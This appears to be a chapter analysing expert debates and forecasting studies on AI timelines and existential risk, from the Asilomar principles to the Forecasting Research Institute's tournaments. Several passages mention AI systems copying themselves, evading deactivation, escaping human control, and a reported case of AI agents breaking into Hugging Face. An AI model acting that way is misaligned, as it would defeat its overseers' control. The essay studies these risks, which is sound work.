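Tegmark also asked how soon superintelligence would follow once AI reached human level, a question that can't be answered with yes or no. His panelists had published very different views on it. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines over decades. Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, had taken seriously the possibility that AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or even hours. The speed matters a great deal because a gradual change would leave time to correct mistakes. Hassabis wanted the leading laboratories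 to coordinate so that they could slow down in the final stages, which is only possible if they can tell when those stages have begun.

The organizers of the two Asilomar meetings invited different people and asked them different questions. In 2009, the AAAI panel doubted that AI would soon improve itself explosively. In 2017, Tegmark's panel agreed almost unanimously that superintelligence was possible. One person could hold both views, so the two results don't show that experts changed their minds.

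The conference also produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. The institute's staff gathered proposals from earlier reports, condensed them into a draft and asked attendees for comments beforehand. At the conference, small groups argued over the wording and suggested changes. The organizers then polled the attendees and kept only the principles that at least 90% of them supported.

Any single principle that met the 90% threshold had a real consensus of attendees behind it, but the threshold guarantees much less about the list as a whole. If a different tenth of the attendees rejected each of ten principles, everyone at the conference would have rejected something. This worst case surely didn't happen, but the threshold doesn't rule it out. The threshold also hides disagreement, because the published list omits anything that only 80% supported.

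The principle on "capability caution" nevertheless records a disagreement. It begins "There being no consensus" and advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. It was cleverly drafted so that people who expected superintelligence and people who doubted it could both sign, since they only had to agree that there was no consensus. The advice still has some content, because a government following it would not plan as though AI will level off below human ability, or as though it can't.

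Some of the other principles commit signatories to less than they seem to. One requires efforts to reduce catastrophic risks to be "commensurate with their expected impact". That means a huge safety programme if the expected impact is enormous and nothing if it is roughly zero, so people who disagree about the risk can all sign. The principle on recursive self-improvement is firmer. It requires strict safety and control measures for any system designed to improve itself rapidly, but doesn't specify the measures or who would check them.

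Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun both signed the principles. Six years later, they took opposing sides in a public debate in Toronto about whether AI threatens human existence.

### The Munk debate

The Munk Debates are a Canadian series in which two teams argue over a motion and the audience votes before and after. In June 2023 the motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Tegmark and Bengio argued for it. LeCun, then at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. Rudyard Griffiths moderated.

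Support for the motion fell from 67% of the audience before the debate to 64% afterwards, while opposition rose from 33% to 36%. Under the series' rules the side that gains votes wins, so LeCun and Mitchell won, even though almost two thirds of the audience still disagreed with them. Someone who heard only that "the sceptics won" would be badly misled about what the audience thought.

The swing is hard to interpret because a net change of three points could mean that 3% of the audience changed their minds, or that 20% moved one way and 17% moved the other. In the second case, the debate would have changed the minds of more than a third of the audience. The votes also recorded only the audience's views, and nobody asked the four experts for a probability before or after the debate.

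Much of the argument was about timelines and language models, though the motion mentioned neither. Tegmark and Bengio thought superhuman AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years and saw language models as good evidence for this. LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive in the same period through other methods, such as his own. Mitchell expected neither route to succeed in the foreseeable future. These disagreements don't settle the motion, because a danger that is decades away can still be a threat.

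LeCun's dates were close to Bengio's, so timelines weren't their main disagreement. LeCun expected engineers to make the systems safe, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to recognise a threat so that engineers would do that work. The useful question was how likely such precautions are to succeed. LeCun believes he knows roughly how to build a human-level system that stays obedient. Debating whether his design would work might have bored a large audience, but it would have got much closer to a crux of their disagreement.

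The disagreement with Mitchell was partly about timelines. She also argued that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as misinformation and bias. This argument about priorities holds only if the risk of extinction is small, which was the point in dispute. At other times the speakers moved from whether there is a threat to what governments should do about it. Someone can believe in the threat and oppose a particular law, or the reverse, so treating the two questions as one makes the sides look further apart than they are.

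Blaming the debaters for all this would be unfair, because the format made them compete for votes, and conceding a point to the other side is a poor way to win them.

### Davos and Montreal, 2025

Panels without a motion have a different weakness, which is that the panelists may not agree on what they are discussing. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Nicholas Thompson moderated a session on AGI with Bengio, Andrew Ng, Yejin Choi of Stanford, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Jonathan Ross of the chip company Groq. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *The Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), Thompson opened with a rule that nobody would spend time defining AGI. He had proposed backstage defining it as the ability of machines to do any intellectual task a human can do, and about half the panelists had accepted.

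Ng hoped to see AGI and superintelligence, perhaps within his lifetime and perhaps in "hundreds of years". Bengio replied that many people expect them much sooner. The rule saved a few minutes, but without a definition, listeners couldn't tell how much of this disagreement was about AI and how much was about words. The panel got into definitions anyway when Wolf said he didn't think there would be an AGI at all, because he expected AI systems to spread over the whole range of ability instead of crossing a threshold.

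The clearest agreement came when Thompson said the most wrong idea in Davos was that the first AI to cross some threshold will improve itself so quickly that its owner can dominate everyone else. Ng agreed that this was wrong. He said AI has helped people design better chips for years, but the loop is slow because even a very clever AI can't build a factory by thinking. His argument addresses a crux of the disagreement, but it concerns hardware, and people who expect an intelligence explosion mostly expect better algorithms to drive it. Digital Watch reports no clear consensus by the end. Thompson closed by having the audience vote on whether to slow AI development down or speed it up, which again recorded the audience's opinions rather than the experts'.

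The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) planned a more academic discussion for its meeting in Montreal that August. IJCAI's *How far are we away from Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025) lists Bengio, Anthony Cohn, Rina Dechter and Heng Ji as panelists. The agenda this time included definitions as well as timelines, milestones and "empirical signals", which is a much better start for finding cruxes. The announcement told readers to expect both clear disagreement and areas of consensus. It did not mention having the panelists write down forecasts before the discussion.

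### Kokotajlo and Erdil, twice

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil have had two long recorded conversations about timelines, three years apart, and they sounded much closer to agreement in the second. The two recordings are the nearest thing in this field to a before-and-after comparison of two named experts.

The 2023 conversation, *AI Timelines*, was a three-hour written dialogue. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, moderated it, and the third participant was Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. Kokotajlo then worked at OpenAI and Erdil at Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. The participants began by forecasting a defined event, when AI systems could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Each also drew a curve showing the probability for each year.

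Habryka first asked each participant which of their own beliefs the other two would most reject. Kokotajlo named two points on which he differed from Cotra. He put less weight on comparisons with the human brain, and he thought developers could train AI mostly on short tasks, with only a little training on long ones. Cotra replied that she now agreed with him on both. Their median forecasts were still nine years apart, because she thought getting AI to work reliably would take larger models and more tinkering than he expected. Kokotajlo admitted that he had been wrong to assume companies would eagerly pursue the fastest route to AGI, but he thought this delayed AGI by only a few years.

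Kokotajlo and Cotra also disagreed about whether transformative AI would arrive while companies could still increase the computing power behind their models just by spending more, as they could in 2023. Within a few years, companies would need the chip industry to expand, which takes longer. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would probably arrive before then, and Cotra thought it would probably arrive afterwards. Habryka judged that the differences they found explained some, but not most, of the gap between them.

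Kokotajlo and Cotra both used a model that estimates how much computing power AGI would need and when companies will have it. Erdil instead disagreed about how far to trust such models. He said that if he fully trusted them, he would more or less agree with Cotra. But he gave only a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think the best such model had captured most of what mattered. If it hadn't, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a long wait.

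This explains how a modest doubt can produce a huge gap in medians. Suppose, with invented figures, that Cotra's curve reaches 80% by 2063, and that if the model is wrong the chance by then is only 20%. Erdil's total would be

½ × 80% + ½ × 20% = 50%

which puts his median at 2063, 27 years after Cotra's. Someone comparing their medians would think they had incompatible pictures of AI. What they mainly disagreed about was how far to trust one picture.

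All three participants also said they would shorten their timelines substantially if an AI trained on one kind of video game could very quickly learn to play another kind. At the end they quantified how much various milestones would change their forecasts. Habryka and colleagues summarize the result as a list of cruxes and report no revised medians.

The second conversation appeared on 27 November 2026. By then Erdil was at Google DeepMind and Kokotajlo was at the AI Futures Project. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, writes that he expected a debate and was surprised by how much the two agreed. They differed most over the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at over 50%. Both thought the difference was not huge and that either figure was high enough to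 require a serious plan.

| When | Event | Kokotajlo | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs | median 4 years away | median 40 years away |
| November 2026 | AI can do all AI research in 2027 | slightly more likely than not | – |
| November 2026 | An intelligence explosion gives AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | over 50% | around 20% |
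| November 2026 | Full automation | – | median 2040 |

In one sense they are now fairly close, because evidence that favoured an intelligence explosion 4 to 1 would take Erdil from 20% to 50%. His dates have also clearly moved, from forty years away in 2023, or 2063, to a median of 2040 for full automation. If full automation includes physical work, it is harder to achieve than replacing remote jobs, so his forecast may have moved by more than 23 years.

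But none of the 2026 figures is an answer to the 2023 question, so nobody can subtract one gap from the other. The 2029 date makes the comparison even harder, because two people can give similar probabilities for the next three years and still disagree widely about the decade after that. Erdil's median of 2040 suggests that this is partly what is happening here.

Even a careful host can report a guest's forecasts imprecisely. Patel writes that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year". In the conversation, Kokotajlo called it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, and thought progress would probably, though not certainly, speed up a lot after that. If superintelligence requires that automation first, it is no more likely than the automation to arrive in 2027, and probably less likely. Patel also introduced him as believing that AI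 is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo immediately corrected this, saying that unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control to AIs with conflicting goals. That is also alarming, but it is a different claim. The discussion helped here by removing a false disagreement before the two men spent time debating it.

Talking to Kokotajlo may have changed Erdil's mind, but we can't tell from their two conversations. AI progressed for three years between them, and Erdil would have seen that progress even if the two had never met. His forecast dates were also changing during that time. In an earlier episode of Patel's podcast, from 2025, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu discussed why AGI would take another three decades. They had just founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Kokotajlo also wasn't the only person arguing with Erdil, who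 compared timelines with his colleague Matthew Barnett on a podcast published by Epoch AI. Erdil also changed employers twice, which gave him new colleagues and probably new information.

Over dinner after the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo and Erdil identified a possible bet. Kokotajlo, who doesn't code, had many ideas for machine-learning experiments. He thought AI assistants could probably do the engineering for most of them within 4 years, while Erdil thought this probably wouldn't happen within 15. Kokotajlo proposed that if it happened within 4 years, Erdil would move towards his view, and if it didn't, he would move towards Erdil's. This is a good example of how to name a crux. It also shows that discussion may play only a small part in reaching agreement, because they found the bet over one dinner but its outcome depends on what AI can do by late 2027.

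The crux from 2023 about video games has also come up again. Erdil predicts that by next year AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games. He may not regard this as the same milestone, since in 2023 he wanted to see AI learn quickly from little experience, not just win. But he expects something close to it within about a year and still predicts full automation in 2040, so it would be worth asking him which obstacle he now thinks will take the remaining thirteen years.

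### The common-ground text

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent within a few years. Later that month, its best-known critics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it. The Limitless Podcast advertised a debate between Kokotajlo and Narayanan as a clash of two visions. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and other members of both groups published a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk* on what they agreed about.

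The two groups agreed on more than the advertisement suggests. Both expected AI to be at least as important as the internet and to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks soon. They thought AI might still fail regularly at everyday tasks, and that "strong AGI", meaning AI with the full generality of human thought, might not arrive in the 2020s. They also agreed that researchers had not yet solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

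These claims are weaker than they first look. Both groups can accept "at least as important as the internet", though one thinks the truth is near that minimum and the other thinks it's far above. "Might not arrive" is compatible with a probability of 30% or 95%. Still, each side conceded something. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that benchmark scores would keep rising, and *AI 2027* accepted that this might not tell us much about ordinary work.

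Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, but that strong AGI would not be one if developers built and deployed it in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept that a machine able to do everything people can do would not be just another appliance, and Kokotajlo accepts that today's chatbots have not broken with economic history. They disagree about whether developers will build and deploy strong AGI soon, and neither side has to think the other is confused about what would follow.

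The rest of the agreement was about policy. Both groups wanted AI companies to be more transparent and accept audits, and governments to develop the expertise to follow what the companies are doing. They thought the spread of AI through the economy was generally good, but that people shouldn't let AI make important decisions or run critical systems. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion, or anything like one, would be bad, and that governments should watch for one.

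The authors disagreed about how likely strong AGI is in the next decade, how fast AI could improve once it automates AI research, and whether superintelligence would escape human control. They also disagreed about the more drastic policies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would make society more fragile, and they prefer to build up its defences. People who fear that a single misaligned system could take over are more drawn to restrictions.

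### Agreeing on what to do

The common-ground essay is a good example of what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) argue that AI policy needs more of these agreements. They worried about a split between people concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those concerned with advanced AI in the long run. They say such an agreement lets a community set aside a theoretical dispute when it appears intractable and both sides share urgent practical problems.

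There is a simple reason why shared action can be easier than a shared forecast. A forecast can be any number from 0% to 100%, while an action often needs only a probability above some threshold. If a measure costs C and prevents harm worth H in the event that an intelligence explosion occurs, it is worth taking when the probability p satisfies

p × H > C, or p > C / H

Suppose the harm is worth 100 units. A reporting rule that costs 1 unit is worth having at any probability above 1%, so Erdil at 20% and Kokotajlo at over 50% should both support it, and they have no need to settle their disagreement. A long pause that costs 30 units has a threshold of 30%. Now the disagreement matters a lot, because the pause looks worthwhile to Kokotajlo and wasteful to Erdil. (The costs are invented, and a real pause might be much cheaper or dearer.)

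On this account, people with different forecasts will agree on light precautions and disagree about burdensome ones, and the cases mostly fit. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the *AI 2027* team on transparency and auditing but not on tight restrictions. In November 2026, Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that there needs to be a plan and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it will need a treaty on superintelligence, but Erdil thought it was too early for a pause.

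The model leaves out timing, which seems to be part of Erdil's objection to pausing. The episode's subtitle is "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake", and someone could make that argument at any probability. The two sides may also disagree about whether a measure helps at all. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that concentrating AI makes society more fragile, restrictions would do more harm than good, and no probability would be high enough to justify them. Agreement on reasons would then be necessary, because the reasons determine whether to support or oppose restrictions.

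Stix and Maas support their case with history. In the 1970s, concern about recombinant DNA led biologists to set shared standards at the first Asilomar conference. In the 1950s and 1960s, a community of technical and social scientists helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles, partly by maintaining strong agreement on concrete policy goals. As a cautionary example, they cite a public quarrel over nanotechnology in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, which reduced the field to a caricature and, they suggest, wasted a chance to interest politicians in developing it responsibly.

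These examples are suggestive, but three cases that Stix and Maas picked themselves can't show that unity causes influence. The missile case is also a poor match for superintelligence. As Stix and Maas describe it, that community formed specifically to oppose anti-missile systems, so its members already agreed on what to do, whereas LeCun and Kokotajlo disagree about that. Stix and Maas also wanted to bridge a narrower gap. Both of their camps wanted governments to do more about AI, while the dispute over superintelligence includes people who want governments to do less.

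The recombinant DNA conference is more encouraging. The biologists there agreed on rules for their own laboratories, and each rule was specific enough that people could tell if someone broke it. The 2017 principles include a commitment that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, which is sensible but lets each company decide what counts as cutting corners. Agreements about superintelligence between people who don't share reasons will probably have to be more like the biologists' rules to work. For instance, companies could commit to telling a named regulator within a week whenever AI does more than a stated share of their research. Someone who expects nothing to come of AI doing research could easily accept this, and someone who expects an intelligence explosion would badly want it.

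### What these discussions cannot show

Organizers chose the participants in nearly every case, usually for reasons that bear on the result. The AAAI panel drew on established researchers, who were likely to be sceptical in 2009. Tegmark's institute, which exists partly because of fears about AI, chose whom to invite to Asilomar in 2017. Bengio took part in Asilomar, the Munk debate and the Davos panel, and was also on IJCAI's programme, so these four events are not independent samples of expert opinion.

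Choosing people because they disagree causes a subtler problem. Habryka invited his three forecasters because their medians were so far apart. Estimates of this kind are noisy, and Habryka and colleagues warn that even the curves in the dialogue were very rough. If someone picks the widest gap available on a given day, part of it will be chance, and the gap will tend to look smaller when measured again, even if the forecasters never speak to each other. This effect, called regression to the mean, may account for little of Erdil's move, which was large. But it would make almost any programme that brought together the most extreme opponents it could find look more effective than it was.

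Joint texts have the opposite bias, because people who can't agree don't publish one. Readers can count the signatures on the 2025 superintelligence statement or the September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion, but not the people who declined to sign. The common-ground essay shows that five or so thoughtful opponents could find common ground, but for the same reason it doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

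There is also no comparison group. To learn whether the 2023 dialogue affected Erdil, someone would have needed to follow similar forecasters who read the same research over the same three years but never talked with Kokotajlo. If their views had changed as much as his did, there would be no reason to attribute his change to the dialogue.

Habryka's dialogue is the only one of these discussions that began by publishing each expert's numerical estimates for a defined event. The experts did not give new estimates at the end, though asking for them would have taken only a few more minutes. In the others, the evidence that views converged is a chair's wording, an audience's vote or, in Patel's case, his judgment that two men agreed more than he had expected. He may well be right, but they might have agreed just as much before the discussion.

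## Structured experiments in getting forecasters to agree

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run two projects that avoid some of these problems. In both, participants gave probabilities for carefully defined events before they met the other side, and again at the end. They mostly forecast the danger from AI rather than the date of superintelligence, but those estimates depend heavily on when the forecaster expects AI to far surpass people.

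### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments, and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. (Some later summaries swap the two numbers.) Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described its four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

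1. Participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organizers combined these teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to discuss the questions together and revise again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could update once more.

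Having participants start alone was a sensible precaution against information cascades. The second stage is more questionable, because it risked group polarization before participants had met anyone who disagreed. Participants explained their forecasts at every stage, writing more than five million words. The organizers had spent about six months writing definitions, some three pages long, so participants had much less room to disagree about words than the Davos panel did.

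The organizers wanted people to be persuasive as well as accurate, so they rewarded accurate forecasts and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This works for questions with answers due in a few years, but it can't reward someone for correctly predicting extinction by 2100. For long-run questions, the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. If the others are trying hard to be accurate, the best way to match them should be to do the same. But someone can also score well just by knowing what the others tend to believe.

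*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI experts and superforecasters changed each other's views little in four months. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe, meaning that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median expert gave 12% and the median superforecaster 2.13%.

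The experts were also more pessimistic than the superforecasters about other dangers, though the gap was smaller. They put the chance of extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6%, while the superforecasters put it at 1%. At one point in his interview, Karger mistakenly cites these figures as the chances for AI alone, which doubles the experts' estimate of the danger from AI.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

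By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. AI had progressed faster than either group expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
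| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters had expected an AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035, and experts had expected it in 2030.

The experts gave each of these results between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress, but this assumes the results are independent. They aren't, because faster-than-expected improvement in language models could explain all four. Together they might be only slightly stronger evidence than the strongest single result, which favours the experts by a bit less than 4 to 1.

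The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in the fields they study, and their AI forecasts did better because AI did progress quickly.

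Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual, a large gain that doesn't require anyone to persuade anyone else.

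The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about each long-term risk. Outsiders therefore can't use short-run accuracy to judge whom to trust about the long run, and neither superforecasters, who gave low estimates, nor the people most worried about AI can cite it as support for their views.

The AI results still bear on the long-run dispute. A superforecaster who thought extinction unlikely because AI would progress slowly should now be more worried, but one who thought it unlikely because killing everybody is very hard has learned almost nothing from an AI result in a mathematics competition. The accuracy scores are also a poor test of whether someone can foresee an unprecedented event, because they cover all sorts of questions, many of which rewarded people for expecting no change. Superforecasters also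 earned their reputation on short-term questions. In one of the competitions that established it, the average question was open for 214 days, whereas the extinction question covers 78 years.

More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would be more relevant than an Olympiad medal, though people could still disagree about what happens next.

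### Eight weeks with the other side

Some readers thought the tournament had failed to produce agreement because participants hadn't engaged enough. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many of them had hardly encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before, and that two months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, wasn't enough to absorb them. FRI tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents carry out together to locate their disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

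FRI recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament (nine superforecasters and two experts), who had all put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, whom it expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

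The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays in which Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could transform the world within decades. They also had three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each of them had a video call with someone from the other camp, where they had to summarize each other's views and look for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these calls and stepped in when arguments on the forum turned combative.

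The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only about 8% in log-odds, the scale on which evidence adds up. It's also doubtful how much of this came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, said they had done so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another of the six cited a better understanding of how often other species went extinct after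 humans arrived, which sounds more like something a person could learn from an opponent. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, but the group's mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

Like Habryka's dialogue, the project had no comparison group. AI was changing quickly at the time, and news about it may also have shifted the forecasts, so the discussions might have had even less effect than the medians suggest, or slightly more.

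### Scoring a crux

Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030. FRI turned 33 of them into questions that took about ten minutes each to forecast, and developed the most promising ideas into questions that took about an hour. For each event, participants gave the probability that it would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe if it did. FRI then calculated the probability of catastrophe that their answers implied if the event didn't happen.

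Rosenberg and colleagues score cruxes by how much people expect to learn from them on average, so a good crux must be able to change someone's mind and have a fair chance of doing so. The median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two separate disasters by 2030, killing large and increasing numbers of people. But sceptics gave these disasters only about a 0.2% chance, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question. Rosenberg and colleagues use the term "red flag" for an event like this, which would change people's minds but is unlikely to happen.

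They call this average the value of information. When someone's probability moves from p to q, the size of the move is

D = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

and the value of the crux is the average over both possible answers:

value = P(yes) × D(yes) + P(no) × D(no)

The logarithms make a move from 0.1% to 0.2% count for more than it would in percentage points. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 20% chance, and gives a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her 20% becomes 28%, and if it doesn't, 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, the crux is worth

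0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 = 0.0045

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217 to her on the same scale. This crux is worth about 2% of that, which makes it a strong one by the project's standards.

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them closer, so Rosenberg and colleagues also scored how much each crux would reduce the disagreement between a sceptic and a concerned participant. The best one asked whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation in the wild. Their example pairs two participants under the aliases Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was concerned:

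| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To weight the two outcomes, the scoring method takes the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds on the METR question, which gives a combined probability of 22.17%. The expected gap is then

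0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

So in 2030, after learning the answer to the best question anyone found, Blake and Yael can expect to be about one percentage point closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues give slightly different figures, an expected gap of 21.48 points and a reduction of 5.35%, apparently because they calculated the percentage on a logarithmic scale and then applied it to the gap in points. Either way, about 95% of the disagreement is expected to remain.

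Blake and Yael would also come closer only if METR didn't find the abilities, because Yael would then be less worried. If METR did find them, Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly move, so they would end up further apart. Blake isn't typical in this respect. The median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but would still be far below the concerned group's. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, which is at least related to what the METR question describes, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people for new forecasts.

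The answers to some questions would be expected to drive the camps apart. The most divisive question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, and if they didn't, it would rise to about 32%. Sceptics' estimates wouldn't change either way, and sceptics gave the researchers only a 3% chance of halving theirs. The combined probability of this is therefore low, and the outcome that leaves a wide gap between the camps is more likely.

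Each camp learned most from questions about whether people like themselves would change their minds. The best question for sceptics was whether the median superforecaster's estimate would reach 5%, and the best for concerned participants was the one about alignment researchers. People can reasonably defer to those whose judgement they trust, but this pattern suggests that persuading a few respected insiders would do more to change minds than another round of argument with outsiders.

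Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median participant in each camp wouldn't have changed their forecast at all on learning that the American economy had grown by 4% a year until 2030, or that the government had made companies test AI systems before deploying them. For the concerned group, a question about explosive economic growth by 2070 was worth 8.9% of the crystal ball, while their best question for 2030 was worth only 2.4%.

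These low scores don't show that the participants were stubborn. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of it ever rising above 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) similarly argues that if one question could be expected to remove most of two people's disagreement, they would probably disagree less to begin with. FRI also asked about each crux separately. It didn't ask how forecasts would change after several surprises in the same direction, which might move people far more than any one of them.

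### Agreement about the next thousand years

The camps were much closer on some questions about the longer run:

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
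| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force determining the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that much of the disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous. That seems partly right, but the question about the next thousand years changed the outcome being forecast as well as the deadline. It asked about severe harm, which included extinction, the loss of half the human population, or average well-being falling below 4 out of 10. Some of the apparent agreement may therefore come from counting milder disasters, and the published medians don't show how much.

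Most surprisingly, the sceptics thought AI would almost certainly beat people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, but wouldn't displace them as the main force in the world for another 350 years. Some sceptics said that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require humans. The Forecasting Research Institute lists this gap among its open questions and asks when the sceptics expect superintelligence. This is similar to Tadepalli's doubt about the step from automated AI research to superintelligence. Even if AI reached human level on schedule, the two camps' main disagreement could remain unresolved.

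The two sides also differed less on policy than on the size of the risk. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance. Reporting only that one camp's estimate was more than a hundred times the other's would leave out how close they were on policy.

### Why so little changed

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the two camps disagreed. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments for both sides, and each camp described the other's case much as the other camp did. Rosenberg and colleagues judged the match themselves, though, and it wasn't perfect. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics left out the claim that *avoiding* extinction would require many things to go right.

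That omission matters because what was left out mirrors the sceptics' favourite argument. They said that extinction requires a long series of events and that each step makes it less likely. Ten steps with an 80% chance each have only an 11% chance of all happening. But if humanity must keep powerful AI under control for 77 years, with a 99.5% chance of success each year, the chance of failing at some point is 32%. (All these figures are invented.) Both calculations are correct, and people will choose between them according to whether they think safety or disaster is the default.

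The camps started from different defaults. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans drove many large mammals to extinction, and expected something similar when AI becomes much more capable than people. Discussion can't do much to reconcile such different priors. People outside FRI's study disagree in this way too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, notes that people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

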